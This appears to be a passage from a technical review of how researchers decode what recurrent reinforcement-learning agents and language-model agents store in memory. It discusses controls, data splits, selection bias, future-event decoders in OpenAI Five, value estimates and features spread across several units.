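Splitting the steps at random would put nearly identical neighbouring steps in both the training and test data, which is the problem Harris found with cross-validation. The safest split assigns each whole episode to either training or testing. Shchendrigin and colleagues recorded 128 episodes per trained agent and used three quarters of them for fitting and the rest for testing. They also computed the averages and variances for rescaling from the training episodes alone.

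The number of test episodes matters more than the number of test steps because steps within an episode are correlated, so 525 steps can carry only as much information as 27 independent samples. Computing a separate score for each test episode shows how much the score varies between episodes.

Fitting a decoder also requires enough episodes. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, studied a transformer agent that condenses older experience into a summary of four tokens with 256 numbers each. They fitted ridge regressions on 64 tasks and tested them on 256 others. With one summary per task, they had only 64 examples for 1,024 weights, so without a penalty the regression could fit any variable perfectly, including random numbers. The large test set makes the result convincing. In a card-counting task, the decoder recovered every count almost perfectly. In a dark room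 with a hidden key and a hidden door, it recovered the key's position well and the door's less well.

### Four controls

A decoder score means little until we know what the same decoder would score without the trained agent's memory.

**Elapsed time.** The researcher fits a decoder that receives only the step number. In the earlier example, where health falls by one point every five steps, this decoder scores a perfect 1 if every episode starts with 100 health points. If starting health varies between 40 and 100, it scores only about 0.10, the square of the −0.32 correlation between step number and health. A memory decoder that scores 0.9 is therefore no evidence that the memory stores health in the first recording, but in the second it is good evidence that the memory holds more than a clock. The time decoder should be able to fit curves, for example by predicting the average health of the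 training episodes at each step number.

A decoder that receives only the current observation, $o_t$, shows how much of the variable is visible at that moment. If the agent sees images, the decoder should receive the feature vector that enters the recurrent layer, because a linear decoder of raw pixels would fail even when the variable is visible on the screen.

The aircraft study shows how much this control could change. Its agent steers a simulated aircraft, and its decoders recovered the aircraft's position from the memory with scores between 0.80 and 0.86. But the agent's observation includes the distances to the boundaries of its 20 by 20 metre region, which give the position away. Even the position some time ago is easy to guess from the current one. The aircraft flies 0.15 metres per step, so 10 steps earlier it was at most 1.5 metres away. If positions spread evenly over the region,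 the variance along each axis is $20^2/12 = 33.3$. Simply answering with the current position would then score at least

$$D = 1 - \frac{1.5^2/2}{33.3} = 0.97$$

The same guess for 30 steps earlier would score 0.70. The decoders scored 0.72 to 0.84 when reading position and intruder distance 10 steps earlier from the memory, and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. The even spread is a rough assumption, and a narrower one would lower the estimated scores for the guess. Still, the position scores don't show that the agent remembers where it was. The distance to the nearest intruder is a better test, because the agent's information about other traffic is often out of date or missing.

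**An untrained agent.** A recurrent network with random weights also carries traces of past observations. For example, the agents whose recurrent weights were never trained still kept a one-bit cue for 128 steps. This control feeds the trained agent's observations to a network of the same design with random weights and fits a new decoder to that network's memory. Letting the untrained agent choose its own actions would not work, because it would go to different places and the two decoders would be given different data.

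The researcher shuffles the variable's values among the memory vectors, fits the decoder again and checks that it scores at chance. A higher score points to an error such as test data leaking into the fit. Shchendrigin and colleagues did this 32 times for each trained agent and got average balanced accuracies between 0.48 and 0.51.

They shuffled labels at single moments, one per corridor. For a variable that changes slowly over an episode, shuffling individual steps makes the test too easy to pass, as it did with the Bitcoin prices. Swapping whole health series between episodes is stricter. If health falls in every episode, a decoder trained on swapped series will still predict it fairly well, and its score shows how much of the decoding accuracy comes from the trend all episodes share.

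The researcher can also combine the time and observation controls by fitting one decoder to the step number and the current observation, and another to those two plus the memory vector. The second decoder's gain in score over the first on test episodes measures what the memory adds.

### Decoding and performance in the 2016 maze agents

Mirowski and colleagues found early evidence, in maze agents, that a better agent doesn't always have a more decodable memory. They divided each maze into cells and trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's cell from its internal state. In an I-shaped maze with nearly identical branches, the classifier was right 87.8% of the time for a plain LSTM agent, but only 68.5% of the time for a more elaborate agent that went straight back to the correct branch once it had found the goal.

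Mirowski and colleagues suggested that the maze's symmetry was the reason, since the agent doesn't need its exact position if the same moves work in both branches. Their memoryless agent is a useful control. In a small maze that never changed, a decoder of its image features identified the correct cell 64.3% of the time, so much of what looks like a memory for places can come from the current view.

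### Measuring how much of the belief is in the memory

Lambrechts and colleagues compared memory with the ideal belief rather than with single variables. They measured mutual information, which is how many bits of information one quantity gives about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated and, unlike a linear decoder's score, it captures nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones.

Nobody can calculate it directly from a sample of memory vectors, so the researchers trained a network $T$ to give high scores to a memory vector $h$ paired with its own belief $b$, and low scores to mismatched pairs. The network's scores give a lower bound:

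$$I(h; b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\left[T(h,b)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right]$$

The bound was tight in the simplest task, a T-maze with a corridor of 50 steps. The maze has 102 possible states before the final turn, so a perfect memory of the state would hold $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits.

The mutual information rose along with the agents' return during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in the 50-step maze and 0.53 in a 100-step one. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one depends on the other. The comparison between architectures is stronger evidence, because after the same amount of training, the types of recurrent network with higher returns also had more information about the belief.

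No agent with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return in either maze, although the final turn depends on only one bit, the cue. Mutual information counts each bit equally, regardless of how much it matters to the reward. The 102 states are 51 positions for each of two cues, so an agent that walked steadily forward and counted its steps would have $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits about the belief and still choose the wrong turn half the time.

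Lambrechts and colleagues partly addressed this by adding variables that wandered at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them. During training, the memory's information about these variables fell while its information about the useful ones rose, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four such variables in the 50-step maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The direction of change during training was therefore a better guide to relevance than the amount of information at the end.

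### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) removed most of the information an observation decoder could use in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents navigated scanned 3D models of real houses without a camera. The agents' only inputs were the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and they were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. In houses they had never entered, they succeeded 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls.

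The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier predicted from the LSTM's hidden and cell states whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but if only a tenth of the steps were collisions, always answering "no" would be 90% accurate. When they limited the classifier to 10 of the memory's 3,072 units, it was still 96% accurate. The agent's position changes less than usual when it hits something, so the information comes from comparing the last two positions, which doesn't require a long memory.

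Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to predict a floor plan of the free space from the agent's final memory vector after each journey. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true free space by the total area they cover. The overlap averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an agent with random weights that was led along the same paths.

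The difference shows that training improved what the memory carries, since the paths and the kind of decoder were the same. It is less clear whether the memory holds a map. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder had learned what houses look like, so some of the map came from that knowledge rather than from the memory. The trained memory could also yield a better floor plan just by preserving the agent's path better than a random one does. Giving the decoder the recorded path directly would show how much of the 32.5% requires information beyond the path.

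Wijmans and colleagues found stronger evidence in a test of behaviour. They trained a second blind agent that started with the first agent's final memory and had to make the same journey. The second agent cut out detours and took shortcuts. It scored 85.0% for efficiency, where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. A memory from an agent with random weights was no more useful than an empty one. The inherited memory helped equally with the journey in reverse, which would be harder with a stored list of turns.

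The first agents' memories were selective. Another decoder predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier and made larger errors on detours, where the path looped back on itself. An agent that has returned from a dead end doesn't need the details of the loop to reach its goal. This selectivity would also help the second agent skip the detours.

When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with agents that had a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that agents with vision can solve the task in simpler ways, and an agent has less need to remember a wall it can see.

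### ForageWorld and the objective for predicting position

The 512-unit agents in ForageWorld, the foraging simulation described earlier, see only a small patch of a large arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained ridge decoders to predict an agent's horizontal and vertical position relative to its starting point from its current memory, using a separate decoder for each time offset. The predictions were better than chance for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The same decoder worked across many different arenas, which all had the same size and orientation.

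They present this as evidence of memory and planning that emerged without an explicit model of the world. But the agents were also trained to output their position relative to the start at every step, with a penalty on the squared error. The output came from a small layer attached to the same memory vector. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without this extra objective, decoding fell to chance.

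Training for reward alone therefore didn't produce a position signal that a linear decoder could recover. In the agents with the objective, the decoder recovered position information that the memory had been trained to contain. This may also explain some of the decoder's accuracy on past and future positions, because an agent that moves at most one cell per step can't be far from where it was 20 steps ago. Comparing this decoder with one that receives only the true current position would show how much the memory adds.

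The agents without the objective moved through the arena much like the others, although they performed worse in large arenas. They may have navigated without tracking their position, or they may have tracked it in a form that a linear decoder can't read.

The same caution applies to the finding that the decoder could not reliably decode position relative to the agent's body orientation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concluded that the agents prefer coordinates relative to the start. But converting between the two systems means multiplying distances by the sine and cosine of the agent's heading, which a linear decoder can't do. A memory that held both position relative to the start and heading could fail this test and still contain everything needed to calculate position relative to the body.

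Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the last 25%, so that it couldn't succeed by matching neighbouring steps. This is much better than a random split of steps, but weaker than a split by whole episode. An agent that settles in the north-west of an arena may stay there until it dies, and its memory will also reflect other lasting features of that arena, such as the kind of terrain. With 512 weights and not many episodes, a decoder can learn to associate that terrain with the north-west, and it will then predict position correctly in the last quarter even if the memory contains no position signal. In Harris's simulations, predicting later trials from earlier ones also gave many false positives when the variable drifted continuously, as position does.

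The split can also make a decoder look worse than it is. The last quarter of an episode contains more returns to known food patches and, usually, the events that lead to the agent's death. A decoder fitted to early exploration may fail there even though the information is present in the memory vector.

The agents without the extra objective serve as a control. They moved through similar arenas in a similar way, so if slow drift or arena features were enough for above-chance decoding, decoding from their memories should also have scored above chance. It scored at chance, which suggests that the split alone didn't create the result. Testing on entirely new episodes would still be the simplest way to settle this.

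### Lost or re-encoded after an override

The aircraft study used decoders to compare the same agent under two conditions. The agent, an LSTM with 64 units, has to reach a destination while avoiding ten moving intruders. It sees the destination's direction for five steps, then goes 40 steps without seeing it. In some flights, a supervisor takes over steering for 10 or 20 steps, as a remote pilot might in an emergency. The agent's memory keeps updating during the override, but from observations produced by the supervisor's actions instead of the agent's own.

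For each random seed, the researchers recorded one flight with an override and one without. They fitted decoders to the uninterrupted flights and applied them to both. Between 15 and 60 steps after the agent regained control, decoding was generally worse in the interrupted flights. The drop was largest and most consistent for past variables and for the agent's next action. It was generally smaller for current variables, which new observations help to restore.

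A decoder fitted to normal flights can fail for two different reasons. The override may have removed the information, or it may have left the information in a form that the old decoder misreads. Suppose one direction in the memory normally equals a variable $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Effect of the override | Direction afterwards | Score of the old decoder | Score of a refitted decoder |
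|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Information lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by a constant | $x + 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sign reversed | $-x$ | −3 | 1 |

The old decoder scores 0 both when the information is gone and when a constant has merely shifted it. Refitting separates the two. The researcher fits a new decoder to interrupted flights and tests it on other interrupted flights. Writing $D_{\text{fit} \to \text{test}}$ for the score, the gap that remains is

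$$\text{within-arm gap} = D_{\text{normal} \to \text{normal}} - D_{\text{override} \to \text{override}}$$

If a linear decoder retrained on later memory vectors recovers about as much as before, the information is still there in a new form. A large drop means that a linear decoder can recover less than before, even after retraining.

The study defines this measure, but its main results use a "corrected gap", which keeps the old decoder and subtracts an estimate of the error due to the mismatch. Any inaccuracy in that estimate affects the corrected gap, so a refitted decoder is easier to interpret.

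Refitting also fails if half of the overrides reverse the sign of the encoding of $x$ and half leave it alone. The best single linear decoder then scores 0, even though every memory still contains $x$. Separate decoders for each type and length of override would help. The score $D$ also depends on the spread of the variable, so an error of 1 metre gives 0.89 when distances have a standard deviation of 3 metres, but 0.75 when the standard deviation is 2 metres. If overrides push aircraft into similar positions, the score falls without any change in the memory.

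Perhaps the most important limitation is that the decoders received the LSTM's hidden state but not its cell state, so they missed anything stored behind a closed output gate. When the researchers gave interrupted and uninterrupted agents identical observations after the override, the cell state accounted for the largest part of the difference in their steering. Some of the information that seemed lost may therefore have been in the cell state, and the researchers note that lower decodability doesn't necessarily mean permanent loss.

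Still, the drop in decoding was associated with worse flying. The researchers divided the pairs of flights into four groups by the size of the corrected gap. The agent succeeded without the override but failed with it in 39% of all pairs in the group with the smallest gap, and in 54% of those in the group with the largest. The association remained after they accounted for how far the override had moved the aircraft, its heading error and the nearest intruder. They also inserted the hidden and cell states from interrupted flights into matching uninterrupted ones, leaving the aircraft where it was, and collisions became 4.6% more common. So the altered memory does some harm by itself, though a decoder can't identify which of its contents are responsible.

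Clearing the memory after the override made collisions more common, presumably because it also erased information that was still useful. Telling the agent about the override worked better. Three redesigned agents were told when the supervisor had replaced their last action and which action they had proposed. Their memories remained easier to decode, and the rate of collisions caused by overrides fell from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06.

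### Decoding only successful episodes

In memory tasks, studying an agent's memory only in successful episodes, to avoid possible noise from failures, can produce a perfect decoder for information that the agent doesn't have.

A T-maze agent might forget the cue and choose its turn from an irrelevant detail of the corridor. Its memory at the junction still contains the planned turn, because the policy computes the action from that memory. Over 100 episodes, the agent turns correctly about 50 times, and in those episodes the planned turn matches the cue. A decoder for the cue can therefore use the planned turn and be correct on every successful episode, including new ones if those are also selected for success. Over all 100 episodes, the same decoder would be correct about half the time.

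The risk is greatest in tasks where success means that the last action matches an early cue. ELMUR (2025), a transformer agent that learns by imitation and carries its memory between segments of an episode, is designed for tasks that require retaining information this way. If a researcher decoded such an agent's memory only in solved episodes, a perfect score for the cue could mean that the memory held the cue or only the next action. Splitting the data by whole episode or shuffling the labels wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the link between cue and action is real in the selected data.

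Shchendrigin and colleagues tested their agent in a chain of 20 corridors, each with a new cue, and checked whether its memory at a junction still contained the cue from the previous corridor. They used the same number of cases for each combination of previous and current cue "without filtering by success", so the data included failures. They fitted a separate decoder for each value of the current cue so that the current cue couldn't help to predict the previous one. In corridors of 50 steps, decoding the previous cue from the LSTM's hidden state gave a balanced accuracy of 0.99. The agent retained this cue even though it was obsolete and had no apparent use.

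Keeping the failures doesn't help much if there are hardly any. When an agent turns correctly 99% of the time, the cue and the action differ in only one case out of 100, so a decoder can rely on either. The researcher can record more episodes in longer corridors, where the agent makes more mistakes, or decode the cue halfway along the corridor, before the turn. The mistakes are the better test, because the agent may already have chosen its turn by the halfway point. If the decoder still outputs the cue when the agent turns the wrong way, the memory held the cue and the policy failed to follow it. If it outputs the wrong turn instead, it was probably reading the planned action.

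The environment can also skew the data toward successes, even if the researcher doesn't filter it. In the four-item Doom task, a wrong item ends the episode, so every memory vector recorded after the third pick-up comes from an episode with three correct pick-ups. In ForageWorld, late steps come only from long-lived agents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had to restrict one comparison across training to steps 1,000 to 6,000 because agents from early in training died too soon. A decoder fitted to late steps is fitted only to the memory of agents that survived that long, and may not work on an agent that is about to make a fatal mistake.

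## Reading coming actions, rewards and dangers from the memory

A researcher can also train a decoder to predict future events from the agent's memory. If an agent died at step 400, the researcher can label step 300 "100 steps before death" and fit a decoder that predicts this label from $h_{300}$. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a similar method to predict future positions in ForageWorld. Such labels are easy to compute from complete episodes but harder to compute from short slices, because the event may lie outside the slice.

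OpenAI's researchers had this problem with OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base and the towers that guard it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent. Each hero has its own copy of an LSTM with 4,096 units, which receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chooses an action 7.5 times per second. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, but the training data came in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds.

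### Labels for events outside the slice

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict coming events from the LSTM's hidden state. They call events such as the fall of a tower milestones. If $x_t$ is 1 when the milestone happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

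with $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step further back. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so a tower that falls in 60 seconds is 450 steps away, and its label is

$$y_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{900}\right)^{450} \approx 0.61$$

The label is 0.78 at 30 seconds, 0.47 at 90 seconds and 0.08 at five minutes. For rewards, the rule adds them up:

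$$y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the size of the reward. If a hero will get one kill 30 seconds from now and another 60 seconds from now, each worth a reward of 1, the label is 0.78 + 0.61 = 1.39. The milestone rule would give 0.78, because it counts only the nearest event.

Both rules work backwards, so they need a starting value at the end of the slice. Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction as that value. Suppose a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins, which is 194 steps after the slice ends. If the decoder correctly outputs 0.81 at the end of the slice, the label at the start is 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.61, the same as if the whole game had been available. If it outputs 0.40, the label is only 0.30. The decoder therefore has to learn from slices in which a tower falls before it can produce good labels for earlier ones. A prediction 90 seconds ahead crosses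 two or three slice boundaries, and errors can carry over at each one.

None of this is necessary for a 525-step Doom episode, because the researcher can compute every label from the finished log. The discounted label also mixes probability with time, so an output of 0.61 could mean a certain event in 60 seconds, a 78% chance of one in 30 seconds, or a 61% chance of an immediate one. Berner and colleagues warn that these outputs are not calibrated probabilities. A decoder that predicts whether a given tower will fall within 30 seconds would be easier to interpret.

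Most of the decoders did not affect the agent's training, because the researchers blocked their error signals from reaching the LSTM. The decoder for the probability of winning did send back a small signal, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the agent learned from reward alone.

### Towers, kills and deaths

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They counted an output as a prediction that the event would happen if it was above a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. Predictions of which buildings the agent's own team would destroy were best after about 10,000 versions of the agent. Predictions of which buildings the enemy would destroy kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The decoders also made correct predictions further in advance when the agent had trained longer, and the researchers conclude that OpenAI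 Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

Those lead times depend partly on the threshold. A perfect decoder with a threshold of 0.61 would first predict each tower's fall 60 seconds ahead, and lowering the threshold to 0.47 would extend this to 90 seconds. Measuring the earliest correct prediction also favours decoders that give many false alarms. In the two minutes before a tower fell, a decoder that predicted a fall at random on 1% of steps would typically do so within about the first 13 seconds, and so could appear to predict the fall about 107 seconds ahead. Raiman and colleagues reported F1 scores, which penalise false alarms, but judging the lead times fairly would also require the false alarm rate at that distance from the fall.

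In one game against the champions, the decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then, the decoder was also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base, and those attacks came 29 seconds later. In another game against the champions, the decoder stopped predicting an attack on one tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

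Other decoders predicted the rewards for kills and the penalties for deaths. The kill prediction rose as two heroes closed in on an enemy. In another scene, the decoder predicted that a hero under attack would die, but the hero narrowly escaped and the prediction fell. Raiman and colleagues suggest using these predictions to tell whether an action is offensive or defensive. They reported recall and F1 scores for buildings but not for kills or deaths, so it is hard to know how typical these scenes are.

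Training a decoder to predict deaths also limits what it can reveal about danger. If an agent escapes from nine out of ten ambushes, the death label during an ambush averages about 0.1 or less, however dangerous the ambush is. The decoder therefore learns the risk that remains after the agent has reacted. To find dangers that the agent handles well, a researcher would have to train the decoder on labels for threats, such as three enemies within range.

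### Prediction or planning

Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or simply does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Successfully decoding future attacks from the agent's memory can't answer this question. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which is about language models, gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could predict its later outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. Similarly, a hero that always attacked the nearest tower would be easy to predict a minute ahead, even if it had no plan.

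The most important control missing from Raiman and colleagues' report is a decoder that receives only the current observation. OpenAI Five's observation is unusually rich, including the positions of visible units, their hit points over the last 16 steps, and the hero's previous action. A hero with few hit points and several enemies nearby will probably die soon, whatever its memory contains. The observation alone can also inform predictions of who will win. These predictions differed between line-ups within the first few frames, when the memory had recorded almost nothing, and OpenAI used them to choose heroes. In one game, the opponents' first choice raised the predicted chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

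Even if the memory did predict better than the observation, the value estimate would explain this more simply than planning. The same LSTM feeds that estimate, in which a reward 14 minutes away still counts for about 37% of its full size. Destroying towers brings reward, so an accurate value estimate has to anticipate their destruction. The memory could therefore contain good forecasts even if the agent chose its actions by habit.

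Raiman and colleagues expected to find plans in the memory because they saw the memory as one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over a long period. But the state of the game also keeps them consistent, since a team that has walked to a tower is still near it a few seconds later, and attacking it is often still the best move.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching means computing something now because it will be useful later. Breadcrumbs are features that are useful now and happen to help later too. The training of OpenAI Five passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds, so an error could not directly train the network to store something a minute earlier. Information about a distant tower had to be useful almost immediately, for example by improving the value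 estimate. The memory could still contain plans, since a plan may also be useful at every step, but breadcrumbs are a serious alternative explanation.

Planning can also mean more than storing an intention. *Before the Choice* (2026) reserves "deliberation" for cases that may involve examining possible outcomes, evaluating them and comparing them to choose an action. A memory could hold a destination that guides the agent even if the agent never compared it with another. When human players chased two heroes away from a tower, the prediction that those heroes would help destroy the tower fell to zero. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but the prediction would also have fallen if the memory held only a forecast and no plan.

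A better test would compare moments with nearly identical observations but different subsequent actions. If a decoder can predict which tower the team will attack from the memory but not from the observation, the memory contains information about the coming choice. *Chameleon* (2026) uses similar situations, in which a robot must choose between targets when its view is ambiguous. A decoder predicted the later target from the robot's working state, in two cases 17 and 10 steps earlier than in a version without the Control-JEPA component. Another decoder, included for comparison, received stored traces of the past but not the working state. However, the same future labels also served as training targets, so the robot might not have developed this information without them.

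A decoder that predicts a sequence of actions one at a time can supply some of the apparent plan itself. After predicting "right, right", it can often predict the next "right" from its own output. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by using a decoder that predicts all the actions at once, so later predictions can't depend on earlier ones. With four possible actions, random guessing gets the first four right only 0.4% of the time. A baseline that repeats the agent's last action would be harder to beat. To show that the agent follows the decoded plan, researchers still have to change the plan in the memory, as later experiments did with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

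### The value estimate

Most agents already contain one decoder of the future, the value estimate, but it combines every kind of future reward in one number.

A fall in value therefore doesn't always mean danger. Suppose the Doom agent is about to collect its third item and will reach the last one 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the small cost per step, its value is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^{50} = 0.80$. One step later it is 0.31, because the agent has already received the reward for the third item. A better sign of unexpected events is the temporal-difference error, which adds the received reward back in:

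$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

For the expected pick-up, the error is $0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.31 - 0.80$, or about zero. If an enemy suddenly appeared and lowered the expected reward, the error would be negative.

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) studied what the value estimate depends on in agents that forage for food. The agents live in a world built with ViZDoom and have a satiety level from 0 to 100 that falls steadily. They die if it reaches 0. Some foods raise it by up to 50 points, and others lower it by up to 25. The reward at each moment is the satiety level, so a good value estimate should depend on it.

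In the recurrent agents, policy and value are linear functions of the GRU's memory vector. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of play and used linear regression to predict the value estimate from satiety and from the time until the next meal. Satiety predicted value in the recurrent agents even when they did not receive it as an input. It did not predict value in memoryless agents without that input, because they could not infer their satiety. For those agents, the time until the next meal was the better predictor, presumably because they could see food ahead.

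Together, the two variables explained about three quarters of the variation in value for memoryless agents that received their satiety level, but only a moderate share for recurrent agents. Sokoloski and colleagues concluded that other relevant variables also influenced the recurrent agents' value estimates. One of these could be food the agent has seen but is now out of view. But a linear regression would also miss some effects of satiety itself. Satiety can't exceed 100, so a meal worth 50 points helps a hungry agent far more than a nearly full agent.

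The recurrent agents also wasted more food than memoryless ones by eating when they were nearly full. Agents that received their satiety level often waited in front of food instead. So the recurrent agents' memory and value estimates reflected satiety, but they didn't use this information to time their meals. However, the recurrent agents were also better at finding food, which may explain some of the extra waste. An agent that usually has 80 satiety points will waste more of a 50-point meal than one that usually has 40, even if both follow the same rule for eating.

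### Editing what a Crafter agent sees

Health, hunger and progress tend to change together during an episode, which makes regressions hard to interpret. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) instead changed one part of the agent's observation at a time and recalculated the value. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health rises or falls by one unit. The agent has no memory, so the experiment shows how a value estimate responds to the current observation, not what a memory vector contains.

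For water, the researchers took 9,473 moments five steps before the agent drank. They set health to 2 or 9 and the internal water level to 0 or 9, then compared the value with and without visible water:

$$\Delta(\text{health}, \text{water level}) = V(\text{water visible}) - V(\text{no water visible})$$

The researchers expected visible water to be worth most to an agent with low health and no water left. This was true in 82.25% of cases, and the equivalent prediction for food held in 83.24%. In the individual comparisons, visible water was worth more to a thirsty agent than to one with a full water level in 98.47% of cases when both had low health. Among thirsty agents, it was worth more at low health than at full health in 85.63% of cases. The value estimate therefore responded more consistently to thirst than to health.

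Other edits tested whether value depends on what the agent can do with an object. An agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Of the four combinations of diamond or no diamond and pickaxe or no pickaxe, having both produced the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random order. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. A ripe plant produced a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. The researchers chose moments just before the agent succeeded, so these results don't show whether it values a distant diamond correctly. They also replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine too.

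The value estimate was high at the start of an episode and fell close to zero as the agent completed its achievements. Without a memory, the agent has no direct record of which ones it has completed. The researchers suspected that it judged its progress from its inventory, so they swapped the inventories between early and late moments of 10,000 episodes. In 89.1% of them, the late inventory lowered the value in both the early and the late scene. Relying on the inventory can make the estimate wrong. A wood pickaxe lets the agent collect stone, but the value of a scene with stone was typically lower when the agent had the pickaxe, because the pickaxe also indicated progress.

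The low values often coincided with the agent entering lava, which ended its life in 69% of episodes and carried no penalty. Just before 71.84% of these deaths, its value estimate was negative, and before 99.2% its food, water or energy was at 2 or below. Staying alive could reduce the agent's discounted reward, since losing a health unit and regaining it 20 steps later gives $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} = -0.018$. A newly trained agent with a penalty of 2 points for death no longer behaved this way. This supports the explanation that the reward scheme caused the behaviour, although more than a quarter of the lava deaths followed a value estimate that was not negative.

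The same edits would need more care with a recurrent agent. If the researcher removes water only from the current observation, $h_{t-1}$ may still contain information about water the agent saw earlier, and the value may barely change. Removing the water from every observation in the episode and rerunning the agent on the edited observations would remove it from both the current observation and the memory. The difference between the values from these two edits would estimate how much the remembered water adds to the value.

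### Signals of a coming need for memory

Language-model agents keep their past as text, which eventually becomes too long, so they may have to compress older parts or recall something they removed earlier. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tested whether a model's internal state indicates these needs before its next action. They used 72,912 decision points from agents working on 600 questions. A language model labelled the points where compression or recall was needed. For each decision point, they recorded 4,096 numbers from the last input position of a frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B.

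They scored the decoders by AUROC, the probability that a decoder ranks a random point with the need above a random point without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A linear decoder scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall on new questions. The controls help to explain these results:

| What the decoder received | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
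| Word frequencies in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Internal state after task instructions only | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Internal state after instructions and recent text | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Internal state after the full text, nonlinear decoder | 0.829 | 0.780 |

The text-only controls covered only the two most recent exchanges, so comparing them with the full-text result would be unfair. When limited to the same short history, the internal state still scored much higher than word frequencies or a text embedding. For compression, though, it scored only slightly higher than the length and number of turns, whose score varied by 0.066 between splits of the data.

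The most revealing control for recall used only the task instructions and scored 0.717 without any record of what the agent had done. Much of the recall signal may therefore come from some tasks requiring old information more often than others, rather than from a need that arises at a particular moment. Comparing decision points within the same task would separate these possibilities.

The labels also come from another model's judgement of what the agent needed, not from what the agent went on to do. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as predictive, not causal. Still, a system that used the compression signal to decide when to shorten the text cut token use by 73% on 260 tasks, while the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4. In that system, Qwen3.5-9B read the text while a different model did the tasks, so the signal came from an observer's internal state rather than the acting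 agent's. The system recalled old information by text similarity and did not use the recall decoder.

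## Finding features spread across many units

A decoder can find only the variables that someone thought to label. Inspecting the units one at a time needs no labels, but it works only if each unit has a single meaning, which training does not guarantee.

### Two variables in two units

Suppose two units, A and B, store an agent's health $x$, scaled from 0 to 1, and whether it has seen an item, $s$, which is 0 or 1:

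$$A = 0.5x + 0.4s, \qquad B = 0.5x - 0.4s$$

| Health | Item seen | Unit A | Unit B | A + B | (A − B) / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | yes | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | no | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 1 |

The sum of the units gives health exactly, and their difference gives "item seen" exactly. Neither unit alone is enough to determine either variable. For example, unit A is 0.50 both in a healthy agent that has seen nothing and in a nearly dead agent that has seen the item.

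If health is evenly distributed over its range and the agent has seen the item half the time, unit A has a correlation of 0.81 with "item seen" and 0.59 with health. Both relationships are real, and a valid test would confirm both. A researcher who stops at the stronger correlation will call A an item unit. The policy can still use either variable on its own. For example, equal weights on A and B make an action depend on health alone.

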